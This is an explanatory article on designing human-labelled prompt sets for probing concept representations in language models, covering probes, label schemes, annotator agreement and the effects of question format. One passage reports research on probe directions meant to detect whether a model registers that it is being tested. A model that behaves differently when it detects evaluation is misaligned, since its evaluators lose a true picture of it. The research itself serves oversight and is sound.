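# Testing concept representations in language models with human-labelled prompts: label design, annotator agreement and consistency across prompt variants

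## What is a concept-labelled prompt set, and what is it meant to show?

A concept-labelled prompt set is a collection of texts in which people have marked whether each text contains a particular concept. The concept can be any property people can name and judge, such as anger, past tense or harmful intent. Researchers run the texts through a language model, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and check whether those numbers differ between texts with and without the concept. They hope to learn whether the model has a representation of the concept, meaning a pattern in those numbers that carries information about the concept.

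Much of the early work was about grammar. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) lists parts of speech and grammatical dependencies among the features researchers had looked for in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. More recent studies often concern conduct and safety. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied detectors for high-stakes situations, replies that could lead to injury, and replies that fail to follow the user's instruction. Developers increasingly use such detectors to monitor deployed models, and a detector built on the wrong labels will flag conversations it shouldn't.

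### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn updates these vectors based on the surrounding text. The vectors at a given layer are called the model's activations at that layer. The standard version of BERT has 768 numbers per token, and larger models have thousands.

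A researcher has to pick a layer to read activations from, and then either a token or a way of averaging over tokens. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes extracting activations from every layer to see where a concept appears. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, read activations only at the last token of each prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole text.

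Here is a toy set of six prompts with labels for three concepts. The last column holds imaginary activations of just two numbers each.

| | Prompt | Anger | Threat | Sarcasm | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You lost my luggage again and nobody picks up the phone. | yes | no | no | (5, 1) |
| 2 | Touch my car once more and I will break your hand. | yes | yes | no | (7, 3) |
| 3 | Great, another delay. Exactly what I needed today. | yes | no | yes | (3, 2) |
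| 4 | Pay by Friday or your boss gets the photos. | no | yes | no | (4, 3) |
| 5 | Sure, because the last three diets went so well. | no | no | yes | (1, 2) |
| 6 | The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40. | no | no | no | (1, 1) |

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. One simple way to get the weights is to subtract the average activation of the other prompts from that of the angry prompts. The three angry prompts average (5, 2) and the other three average (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 0). This difference is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that the researcher takes to stand for anger. Using it as the weights gives the angry prompts scores of 15, 21 and 9, and the others 12, 3 and 3.

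Researchers often grade such scores using AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three angry prompts and three others make nine pairs, and the angry prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In the remaining pair, the sarcastic complaint (9) scores below the blackmail note (12). A real study would compute AUROC on prompts that were not used to build the vector.

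In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used the same method at scale to build vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories per emotion, averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed directions along which emotionally neutral text varied a lot. Each story's label came from the instruction used to generate it, and they checked ten stories by hand for each of thirty emotions. In a human-labelled set, people instead read existing text and decide what is in it.

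Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that single neurons in a language model often respond to unrelated inputs, because the model encodes a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of a very large stock (16,000 to a million in the ones that Kantamneni and colleagues tested). Labels are still needed to find which feature, if any, corresponds to a concept such as anger. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, for instance, kept the 1,024 features whose average activity differed most between labelled classes and trained a linear probe on those. It is doubtful whether using these features helps, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent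 gain over probes on the raw activations across 113 labelled datasets.

### Why one prompt needs several labels

In single-choice labelling, an annotator assigns each text one category or none. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) defines multi-label annotation as allowing a text to have none, one, several or all of the labels. Single-choice labelling is awkward for ordinary writing because a sentence can express more than one emotion. Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, give the example "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home", for which any single emotion label would leave out either the anger or the joy.

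Such cases are common enough to matter. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had raters label 58,000 Reddit comments for 27 emotions and let them pick more than one. Öhman and Mohammad counted 207,814 individual judgements in the raw data, of which 35,994 named two or more emotions. About one in six of those combined an emotion the dataset classes as positive with one it classes as negative. The share was still 15% among multi-label judgements of single-sentence comments, so the mixing is not just a result of long, rambling comments. However, 83% of comments in *GoEmotions* carry only one label, while 15% carry two and 2% carry three. A researcher who needs many prompts that are both angry and threatening will probably have to search for them.

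In the toy set, a forced choice between labels changes what the probe measures. Suppose the annotator has to file prompt 2 under threat and prompt 3 under sarcasm. Prompt 1 is then the only text labelled as anger, and two plainly angry prompts become examples of *not* anger. The concept vector changes from (3, 0) to (1.8, −1.2). The two threats happen to have the highest second numbers, so the new vector lowers the score of threatening prompts. It is still named "anger", but it now stands for something like anger without menace.

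### The chain from concept to claim

A study that ends with "the model represents anger" has passed through several steps, and it can go wrong at any of them.

A study that labels text for anger has to define anger. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, point out that "emotion recognition" can refer to what the speaker feels, what the text conveys, or what a reader feels in response. They chose to label what most people would think the speaker might have felt. A study that doesn't specify which meaning it uses may collect labels for two or three different concepts under one name.

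People then judge the texts, and they can make errors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by the item, such as confusing phrasing, from errors caused by circumstances, such as a tired participant. Sarcasm is also hard to spot without context, and the *GoEmotions* raters saw each comment without its author or the forum it came from.

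A rule turns the annotators' judgements into a label. In *BRIGHTER*, annotators select every emotion that applies and rate its intensity from 0 to 3. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rate it above zero and the average rating exceeds 0.5. The label can therefore depend on the number of annotators. If two annotators rate anger at 1 and the rest rate it at 0, the text is labelled angry when there are three annotators (an average of 0.67) but not when there are five (an average of 0.4).

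Next, the researcher trains a probe to predict the label from the activations. A high score may come from something that accompanies the concept, such as punctuation or topic, or from a probe flexible enough to memorise its training examples. Ferreira and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and reporting how much better it does on the real ones, which researchers call selectivity. A low score is also ambiguous, since a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form.

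Predicting a label from a model's activations shows that they contain information correlated with the label, but not that the model's output depends on that information. Steering tests this dependence more directly by adding a concept vector to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector while the model read descriptions of activities, its preference for those activities rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess). The "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Even in this experiment, people supplied the list of concepts. The model's own categories may differ from these concepts, which would make human labels an imperfect standard for judging them.

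### Reliability and validity

The distinction between reliability and validity in measurement theory helps sort these failures. Reliability is how far repeated measurements agree, and validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture.

Annotators can agree with each other and still label the wrong thing, much as a bathroom scale set 3 kg too high gives consistent but wrong readings. A 70 kg person who steps on that scale three times might get 73.0, 73.1 and 73.0, and averaging more readings would reduce the scatter but not the 3 kg error. Similarly, if all the annotators take "anger" to mean swearing, they will agree almost perfectly and a probe trained on their labels may reach an AUROC near 1, but both results will be about swearing.

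The faulty scale still puts people in the right order, so it can be used to find out who is heavier. Validity therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from the number. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) frames the question as what scores signify, and treats validity as an argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) adds that researchers must establish validity by observation, not by definition. Two standard checks apply to prompt sets. Scores for anger should correlate with other measures of anger (convergent validity) and stay distinct from measures of other things (discriminant validity). A multi-label set is well suited to the discriminant check. For example, prompt 4 in the toy set is a threat without anger, so its high score suggests that the vector has also picked up some threat.

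Agreement between annotators, which can be measured with several coefficients, is also different from the reliability of the final label. Muhammad and colleagues note that pooling judgments from more annotators tends to make the final label more repeatable, even though the individuals agree no more than before.

### How much data, and of what kind

For years researchers chose the size of probing datasets largely by habit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found sizes from a few hundred to more than 100,000 examples in common collections and proposed a way to calculate the number. Their question was how much data it takes to tell two set-ups apart, for example probes on two different models. They used a bound from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the trained probe is within

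$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best accuracy any probe of its type could reach, where *n* is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of different probes that are possible. The researcher measures the accuracy gap in a small pilot study, sets the bound equal to half of it, and solves for *n*. Halving the gap quadruples the data.

The numbers this produced are doubtful because Zhu and colleagues appear to have miscounted the possible probes. A probe with *D* + 1 weights, each with 2³² possible values, has (2³²) to the power *D* + 1 possible settings, but they used 2³² × (*D* + 1). For a gap of 13 percentage points, they recommended about 22,000 training examples. The corrected count gives roughly 8 million, which is too many to be a useful recommendation.

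Their simulations do not depend on that count. They repeatedly drew test sets of various sizes and recorded how often a statistical test detected the difference between two systems, aiming for 80% of the time. BERT and GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word, differed by about 3 points at telling past from present tense. For that difference, 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough. BERT and a copy they had damaged with scrambled text differed by about 13 points at spotting swapped words, and 256 examples were enough to detect this.

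Training one usable probe takes far less labelled data. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), probes trained on 100 labels matched or beat the model's own direct answer in eight of twelve combinations of model and topic, and probes trained on 250 labels did so in eleven. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on only one to ten positive examples and found that adding many negative examples raised AUROC by about 0.05 over balanced training, on both spam and honesty detection. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit nearly vanished.

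The concept makes a big difference to these figures. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 machine-written conversations and noted the size at which half of the eventual improvement had arrived. The median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions. Yet for any single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples of that same kind were enough under all three concepts. What differed was transfer. Examples of one kind of high-stakes situation served almost fully for the others, whereas an unjustified refusal and a contradicted source, both failures to follow instructions, taught the probe little about each other. Breadth of coverage thus matters more for some concepts than for others. (Language models supplied most of these labels, with partial checks by hand, so sets with noisier human labels may need more.)

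The wording of prompts can matter more than the size of the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined vectors meant to capture whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrapped the same task texts in 36 combinations of framing, pairing each of six that announced a test with each of six that suggested ordinary use. Two vectors from the same framing but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Vectors from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing, so the wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested.

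Noël also estimated how reliably such scores rank the four models, on a scale where 0.80 is the conventional target. With one framing, the reliability was 0.018. Adding unlimited tasks under that framing would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. These figures are imprecise because they come from only four models, and two other model families gave different ones. But in those families too, the framing affected the ranking more than the choice of tasks did. Current practice uses one framing, but Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs at least about nine if the models differ as much as published results imply.

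## How should the concepts, the labels and the questions to annotators be designed?

Annotators work from a definition, a list of labels and a question. Changing any of these can change which prompts they label as, for example, angry, and so can change what a probe trained on those labels detects.

### Definitions, examples and counterexamples

A definition has to settle borderline cases, so annotators need examples of what it includes and what it excludes. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the US label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Their tutorial defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. It then gave three tweets that fit the definition and one that did not, which repeated a sports team's name, a slur, in order to call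 the name racist. Without that counterexample, an annotator could reasonably mark every tweet containing a slur as hate speech, and a probe trained on the labels might detect little more than slurs.

A definition can also conflict with its examples, as one in the tutorial does. The tutorial defined offensive language as highly offensive language that does *not* meet the requirements of hate speech, which makes the two labels mutually exclusive. A few lines later it gave an example of a tweet that contains both. Annotators would mark one label or two for such a tweet, depending on whether they followed the definition or the example.

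Written rules for what to leave out also help. Michelli, Tong and Shutova (2024), in *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use*, sorted metaphors into nine categories by purpose, such as persuading, explaining or amusing. Their guidelines described each category with examples. The guidelines excluded fixed idioms ("no room to swing a cat"), stock interjections and phrases with too little context to interpret. This removed nearly a fifth of the metaphors, reducing the set from 1,214 to 988.

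### How fine the categories should be

Fine-grained categories record more detail, but the same text can often fit two neighbouring ones. In *GoEmotions*, the collection of 58,009 Reddit comments introduced above, Demszky and colleagues defined fear as "Being afraid or worried" and nervousness as "Apprehension, worry, anxiety", so a worried comment fits both. They also defined annoyance as mild anger, which makes the two labels different degrees of the same emotion. If a rater marks a mildly angry comment only as annoyance, it becomes a negative example of anger.

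Demszky and colleagues trained BERT to predict the labels and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. It averaged 0.46 over the 27 emotions and Neutral, 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six broad groups, and 0.69 for positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Part of this gain comes from the merging itself, because confusing fear with nervousness no longer counts as an error. They also found evidence for keeping the fine categories, since different raters' judgements correlated along 27 separate dimensions, all statistically significant. However, a significant correlation can still be weak, and raters agreed least on grief and nervousness.

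*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) also shows the trade-off. It compared existing human labels with GPT-4's. The two matched exactly on about three quarters of sampled texts from ISEAR, a set of personal reports each labelled with one of seven emotions, but on only about a tenth of those from *GoEmotions*. The comparison exaggerates the effect of using finer labels, because a *GoEmotions* text can have several labels, all of which must match, and the sample favoured rare emotions. Niu and colleagues still concluded that larger label lists allow more precise descriptions.

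Even a label that seems basic, such as fear, may not transfer from one dataset to another. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one language model with a separate output for each of three datasets: *GoEmotions*, *BRIGHTER* and XED, a set of film subtitles labelled for eight emotions. On the same 2,765 texts from *BRIGHTER*, the output trained on *BRIGHTER*'s fear label flagged 70.8% as fearful, while the one trained on *GoEmotions* flagged 7.6%.

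Little of the disagreement over fear comes from *GoEmotions* annotators labelling texts as nervousness instead. When Öhman and Koufakou combined the two categories, the average gap between the predicted probabilities fell only from 0.517 to 0.507. Differences in how often each dataset's annotators had used a label explained more, accounting for about half of the mismatch in scale across 30 comparisons of same-named labels. The two fear outputs also ranked the texts in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), so most of their disagreement is about the threshold for fear.

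Surprise was a harder case because the rankings from XED and *BRIGHTER* correlated at only 0.33 on the *BRIGHTER* texts, and changing the threshold doesn't change the order of a ranking. Öhman and Koufakou also compared tweets from 2016 and 2017. The *BRIGHTER* output showed more surprise in the 2016 tweets, while the XED output showed more in the 2017 tweets. We therefore can't assume that a vector built from one dataset's surprise labels represents surprise in general.

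### Labels that exclude, overlap or nest

Studies have related hate speech and offensive language in three ways. The researchers who first labelled the tweets that Kern and colleagues used treated the two as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues found that too restrictive and let annotators mark both. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) treats hate speech as a type of offensive language. Its annotators first decide whether a comment is offensive and, if so, whether it targets a group, which makes it hate speech.

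A hateful tweet is a negative example of offensive language under the exclusive scheme, a positive example under the nested scheme, and either one under the overlapping scheme, depending on the annotator. The same tweet could therefore have different labels in the training data for an "offensive language" probe, depending on the scheme.

Nesting saves work because most comments need only one answer. However, an annotator who notices that each "yes" brings more questions has an incentive to answer "no" falsely. Kern and colleagues point to survey research in which respondents gave false answers to shorten a questionnaire. Nesting also leaves gaps in the data, because annotators don't answer the later questions about a comment they judge inoffensive. The researcher then has to decide whether each gap means "no" or "not asked". For hate speech, "no" follows from the definition, but it would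 not follow for a later question such as whether the comment supports the news article it responds to.

### "None", "neutral" and "unclear"

If annotators can only mark concepts as present, a blank answer can mean that none is present, that the annotator could not tell, or that the annotator skipped the item. Separate options distinguish these cases. For example, Michelli and colleagues added a dummy category for metaphors to which the annotator could not assign any intention.

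In *GoEmotions*, raters were to choose Neutral if they were not certain that *any* emotion was expressed. The label therefore covers both comments with no emotion and comments that are, for example, probably sad. Neutral makes up 26% of all the labels, and a researcher who uses those comments as the emotion-free baseline for a concept vector will also subtract some faint emotion.

Raters could also tick a box for comments that were particularly difficult to label, and then leave the emotions blank. Demszky and colleagues removed every comment for which no emotion was selected. The difficult comments would have been useful for checking how a detector behaves when people are unsure.

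### Yes/no or graded answers

A yes/no question makes each annotator choose their own cut-off. If annotators rate intensity instead, as on the 0-to-3 scale in *BRIGHTER*, the researcher can set the cut-off and later change it to check whether the results hold. But people use scales differently, and Öhman and Koufakou cite earlier findings that relative judgements of emotion, such as which of several texts is the angriest, are more reliable than ratings. Relative judgements also suit evaluating probes fairly well, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

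Intensity is also different from confidence. A rater can be sure that a text is slightly angry, or unsure whether a text is furious or joking. The *GoEmotions* raters had one tick box for both. They were told to mark only emotions they were "reasonably confident" of, so they probably left many faint ones unmarked. A study that needs to distinguish intensity from confidence has to ask about each separately.

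### Whose state the annotators judge

The sentence "My sister was furious when she heard" mentions anger, but the writer may be amused and the reader indifferent. *GoEmotions* asked raters to identify the emotions expressed by the writer, which they can only infer from the text.

The enISEAR dataset can be used to check such inferences. People described 1,001 events in which they had felt a given emotion. The researchers removed the emotion word, and five annotators per text chose from seven emotions. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) compared the choices with the writers' own emotions. The annotators were wrong 27.8% of the time for texts by men and 23.6% for texts by women. Taking the majority of the five answers reduced these error rates only to 23.4% and 18.2%.

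Some of these texts probably contain too little information for a person or a model to recover the writer's emotion. The readers' shared judgement is therefore the fairer standard for testing what a model picks up from text. The writer's own report is the right standard for claims about what people feel, for instance when a company wants to detect distressed users.

### How *GoEmotions* was made

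Researchers still use *GoEmotions* (2020) to study the internals of language models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used it as the primary dataset for examining Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B. Choices that Demszky and colleagues made for training a classifier therefore affect conclusions about how models organise emotion.

They started from Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019 and kept those of 3 to 30 tokens. They removed comments with offensive or adult words but kept milder vulgarity, which they considered central to negative emotions. Then they trained a pilot model on about 2,200 labelled comments and used its predictions to balance the rest. They dropped forums in which the model rated more than 30% of comments neutral, or less than 20% positive, negative or ambiguous, and capped the number of comments per predicted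 emotion at the median count. That left 315,000 comments from 482 forums, from which they drew a random sample for labelling.

The cap applies to the emotion the pilot model *predicted*, so a common emotion will tend to include more atypical examples in *GoEmotions* than it does on Reddit. Suppose that 10,000 comments express admiration, and that the model classifies 8,000 of them correctly and the other 2,000 as rarer emotions. If the cap keeps a quarter of the comments predicted to express admiration and all of those predicted to express a rarer emotion, 2,000 correctly classified and 2,000 misclassified comments remain. The misclassified share of the admiring comments has risen from 20% to 50%. These numbers are invented, and the real shift depends on the pilot model's error rates.

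Balancing removed forums with a high share of neutral comments, so the comments not labelled as angry express other emotions more often than ordinary Reddit comments do. They are a demanding test of whether a probe can tell anger from sadness, but a poor measure of how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary text. The prevalence figures also reflect the sampling procedure as much as Reddit itself. Even after balancing, admiration was 30 times as frequent as grief.

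All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Three labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. Raters had a written definition and a few example texts for each emotion, and saw the emotions in a table arranged by sentiment. The workload was very uneven, so the habits of a few busy raters could have influenced a large part of the dataset. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used the 54,263 comments on which at least two raters agreed, and reports an average of 2,371 comments per rater with a standard deviation of 2,180.

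The raters saw the full comments, but the released version replaces personal names and religious terms with the placeholders [NAME] and [RELIGION], so models read slightly different texts from the ones the raters labelled. One released comment, labelled as sadness, is "[NAME] wept." The original was presumably "Jesus wept", which is often an expression of exasperation. A rater could use the name to decide between sadness and exasperation, but a model that receives the placeholder cannot. If a label depended on the name, a model's failure to match it would not be evidence about how the model represents the emotion.

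### How many of the labels are wrong?

The best-known estimate comes from Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling. It asked its own workers whether the original labels of 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and counted strong errors in 308 (The Next Web, July 2022). Allowing only for sampling error, the rate is roughly 28% to 34%. The labels in the published examples are hard to defend. "daaaaaamn girl!" is labelled as anger, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love.

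Surge AI blamed the missing context and the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang, politics and Reddit jokes. Demszky and colleagues had cited research on tone of voice in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But people who share the same set of emotions can still misread each other's slang.

The 30% figure has weaknesses too. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding errors, and its blog post doesn't precisely define a strong error or report any measure of agreement among its workers. Several examples in the post contain the [NAME] placeholder, so the workers may have judged the masked text.

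In a more careful comparison, Niu and colleagues showed 59 evaluators the human label and GPT-4's label side by side, without saying which was which, and had them rate each from 1 (totally inaccurate) to 7. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels. That preference doesn't give an error rate for *GoEmotions*, because the less preferred of two labels can still be accurate. The sample also included other datasets, favoured rare emotions, and excluded every text on which the human and GPT-4 labels were identical, which presumably removed many easy and correct cases. The share of poor labels in *GoEmotions* is clearly large enough to matter, but neither study establishes what it is.

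### Experiments that changed only the question

People tend to select fewer items from a list headed "check all that apply" than when they answer a yes/no question about each item. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, randomly assigned students at Washington State University to one format or the other. The questions covered topics such as which campus services they used and which words described the campus. In 16 comparisons across two web surveys and one paper survey, students marked an average of 4.1 options in the check-all format and said yes to 5.0 in the yes/no format. All 16 differences were in the same direction, and 15 were statistically significant. The lists averaged 12.5 options, so the share selected rose from about 33% to 40%.

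People seem to select more options in the yes/no format because they think more about their answers. In the web surveys, students spent about two and a half times as long on yes/no questions as on check-all questions. Among students given the check-all format, slower ones marked 5.6 options on average and faster ones 3.7. The faster students also favoured options at the top of the list, which suggests that they stopped once they had an acceptable answer.

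An alternative explanation is that people say "yes" to be agreeable. Smyth and colleagues tested this on two questions by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" option. If hesitant students had been choosing "yes" out of politeness, the new option should have drawn answers away from "yes". It did not, and on one of the questions it drew answers mostly from "no".

Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that the yes/no format gave similar results by telephone and on the web. The difference between the yes/no and select-all formats varies between studies. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists differences of 24% for *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015), 7.3% for a 2019 Pew Research Center experiment and 3.1% for its own survey. These figures need some caution, because MeasuringU also lists 0.8%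 for the 2006 study, whose own numbers imply about 7 percentage points. Pew has since adopted the yes/no format as its policy.

Kern and colleagues extended the question to text annotation. They randomly assigned annotators to five versions of the same task and collected three judgements per tweet in each version.

| Version | What the annotator saw | Offensive (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
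| A | Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| B | Hate speech, then offensive language on the next screen | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| C | Offensive language, then hate speech on the next screen | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that annotators may have stopped after one label, or that seeing the two side by side led them to exaggerate the difference. The contradictory definition of offensive language could have had the same effect, since the need to choose between the labels is most obvious when they share a screen.

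For offensive language, the majority labels from version A also agreed less with those from the other four versions than those four did with one another. Hate speech labels showed no such pattern, and some of the disagreement on them may be due to having different people in each group. BERT models trained on the version A labels were slightly worse at detecting offensive language, with an accuracy (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77% against 79% to 80% for the others, but no version was best overall.

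A single screen does not always lower the count, though. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both labels were on one screen, and 34% to 35% when they were on separate screens. The effect of a layout is therefore hard to predict. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts within one dataset so that no one layout shapes all the labels.

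Replacing the annotators with language models does not remove the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 task designs, three times each, for about 756,000 labels per concept. It found that the labels were reliable but sensitive to the task design.

### One answer or every defensible answer

In these experiments annotators could mark both labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied what is lost when a rater who finds two answers reasonable has to give only one. They call this forced choice, though survey researchers use that term for asking a yes/no question about each item. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer they find reasonable.

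Suppose ten people judge whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Four think it clearly is, four think it clearly isn't, and two find both answers reasonable. If those two have to choose and pick "not toxic", 40% of the answers are "toxic", and under a majority rule the comment counts as not toxic. If raters can instead give a response set, meaning every answer they find reasonable, 60% include "toxic" and the comment counts as toxic. Six people certain that the comment was not toxic would have produced the same single answers, so no later analysis of those answers can tell the two cases apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove this in general, and show that no information is lost if the options cover every combination of answers, for example by adding "maybe" for raters who accept both.

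In their simulations of choosing a language model to replace human raters, one rating per item with the "maybe" option was as useful as three without it. They also re-analysed Civil Comments, a set of online comments for which each rater had given a single answer about a comment's toxicity. Nobody had collected response sets, so they assumed various values for the chance that a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

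With that chance at zero, Mistral Small was the worst detector, and its decisions matched the human labels on 6% of the comments. At 0.4, they matched on all of them. The model's answers had not changed, so the human labels of more than nine in ten comments must have flipped from "not toxic" to "toxic". A value of 0.4 may be unrealistically high, but the example shows how much a model's score can depend on an assumption about what people meant by "no". The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that standard methods can select a model that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

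### Unticked boxes as negative examples

Smyth and colleagues give three reasons why someone might leave a box blank: the option does not apply, the person is undecided, or the person overlooked it. Text annotators have at least one more reason, when the concept is present but less important than another they have already marked. Probes are normally trained on all these blanks as examples of the concept's absence.

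The experiments give a rough idea of how many blanks are misleading. If the yes/no answers in the 2006 surveys were right, about one in ten blanks in the check-all format should have been a yes. Comparing versions A and B of the tweet task in the same way gives about 15% for offensive language. *GoEmotions* has a further source of false negatives. Its standard filtered version deletes any emotion that only one rater chose, so a comment in which one of three raters saw anger becomes a negative example of anger.

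These errors can make the wrong probe score higher. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts contain anger, but annotators mark only 33 because something else stands out more in the other seven. A perfect anger detector scores all 40 above the remaining 60. Under these labels, the seven unmarked prompts count as false positives, and the detector's AUROC is about 0.95 (if it scores the seven no differently from the other angry prompts). A probe that responds only when anger is the *main* emotion would reach 1.0, so a researcher comparing AUROCs would choose it.

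It is therefore worth paying annotators to answer a separate yes/no question, with a "can't tell" option, for each concept a study tests. If the labels already exist, annotators can recheck a random sample of the blanks to estimate how many should have been a yes. Where annotators were never asked about a concept, the missing answers should be left out of the training data. For example, when Öhman and Koufakou combined their three datasets, they treated the answer as missing, rather than as a no, wherever a dataset had no label for an emotion.

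## How many people should label each prompt, and how is their agreement measured?

A researcher needs labels from at least two people to check whether they label a prompt the same way. With several labels per prompt, the researcher can also average out some of the annotators' mistakes. But each extra label costs about as much as the first label on a new prompt.

### Who labels which prompts

In the fullest design, every annotator labels every prompt. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, give a rare example, DICES, in which 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. If one rater marks twice as many conversations unsafe as the others, that rater must be stricter, because everyone saw the same material. The design also shows the full spread of opinion on each conversation, but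 it required about 43,000 judgements.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) describes a design that needs fewer judgements. Annotators first label a shared set of items, then divide up the rest. With four annotators and 1,000 prompts, 100 of them shared, this takes 1,300 judgements instead of 4,000. Researchers can use agreement on the shared prompts to judge how far to trust the solo labels, provided that the shared prompts are a random sample and the annotators keep working in the same way. They may not, because fatigue and growing familiarity with the task can change people's labels over time, as *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) notes. Spreading the shared prompts throughout the job, without telling annotators which they are, would catch such drift. Rare concepts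 also need a larger shared set, because if 5% of prompts are threatening, 100 shared prompts will contain only about five threats.

A solo label contains all of one person's errors. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, distinguishes the reliability of a single annotator's score from that of an average over several. If a single score has reliability *r* and the annotators' errors are independent, the average of *k* scores has reliability

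$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With *r* = 0.5, three annotators reach 0.75 and five reach 0.83.

Researchers can also start with a few annotators for each prompt and add more only when the first few disagree, as *GoEmotions* did. This saves money because most prompts need no further labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated collecting labels for each item only until the answer seemed certain enough, and found that the same budget then covered roughly 23% to 50% more examples.

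However, the extra labels distort any agreement figure that includes them. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 prompts about whether anger is present, and a third person labels the other 20. On each of those 20, one of the three pairs of annotators now agrees. Averaging over prompts gives an agreement of (80 + 20/3)/100, or 0.87, while counting all pairs together gives 100 matches out of 140, or 0.71. Neither figure equals the original annotators' agreement of 0.80. The difficult prompts also have more labels, which can skew the estimate of how common anger is. The simplest remedy is to calculate agreement from the first two labels only, because the researcher requested those before seeing any answers.

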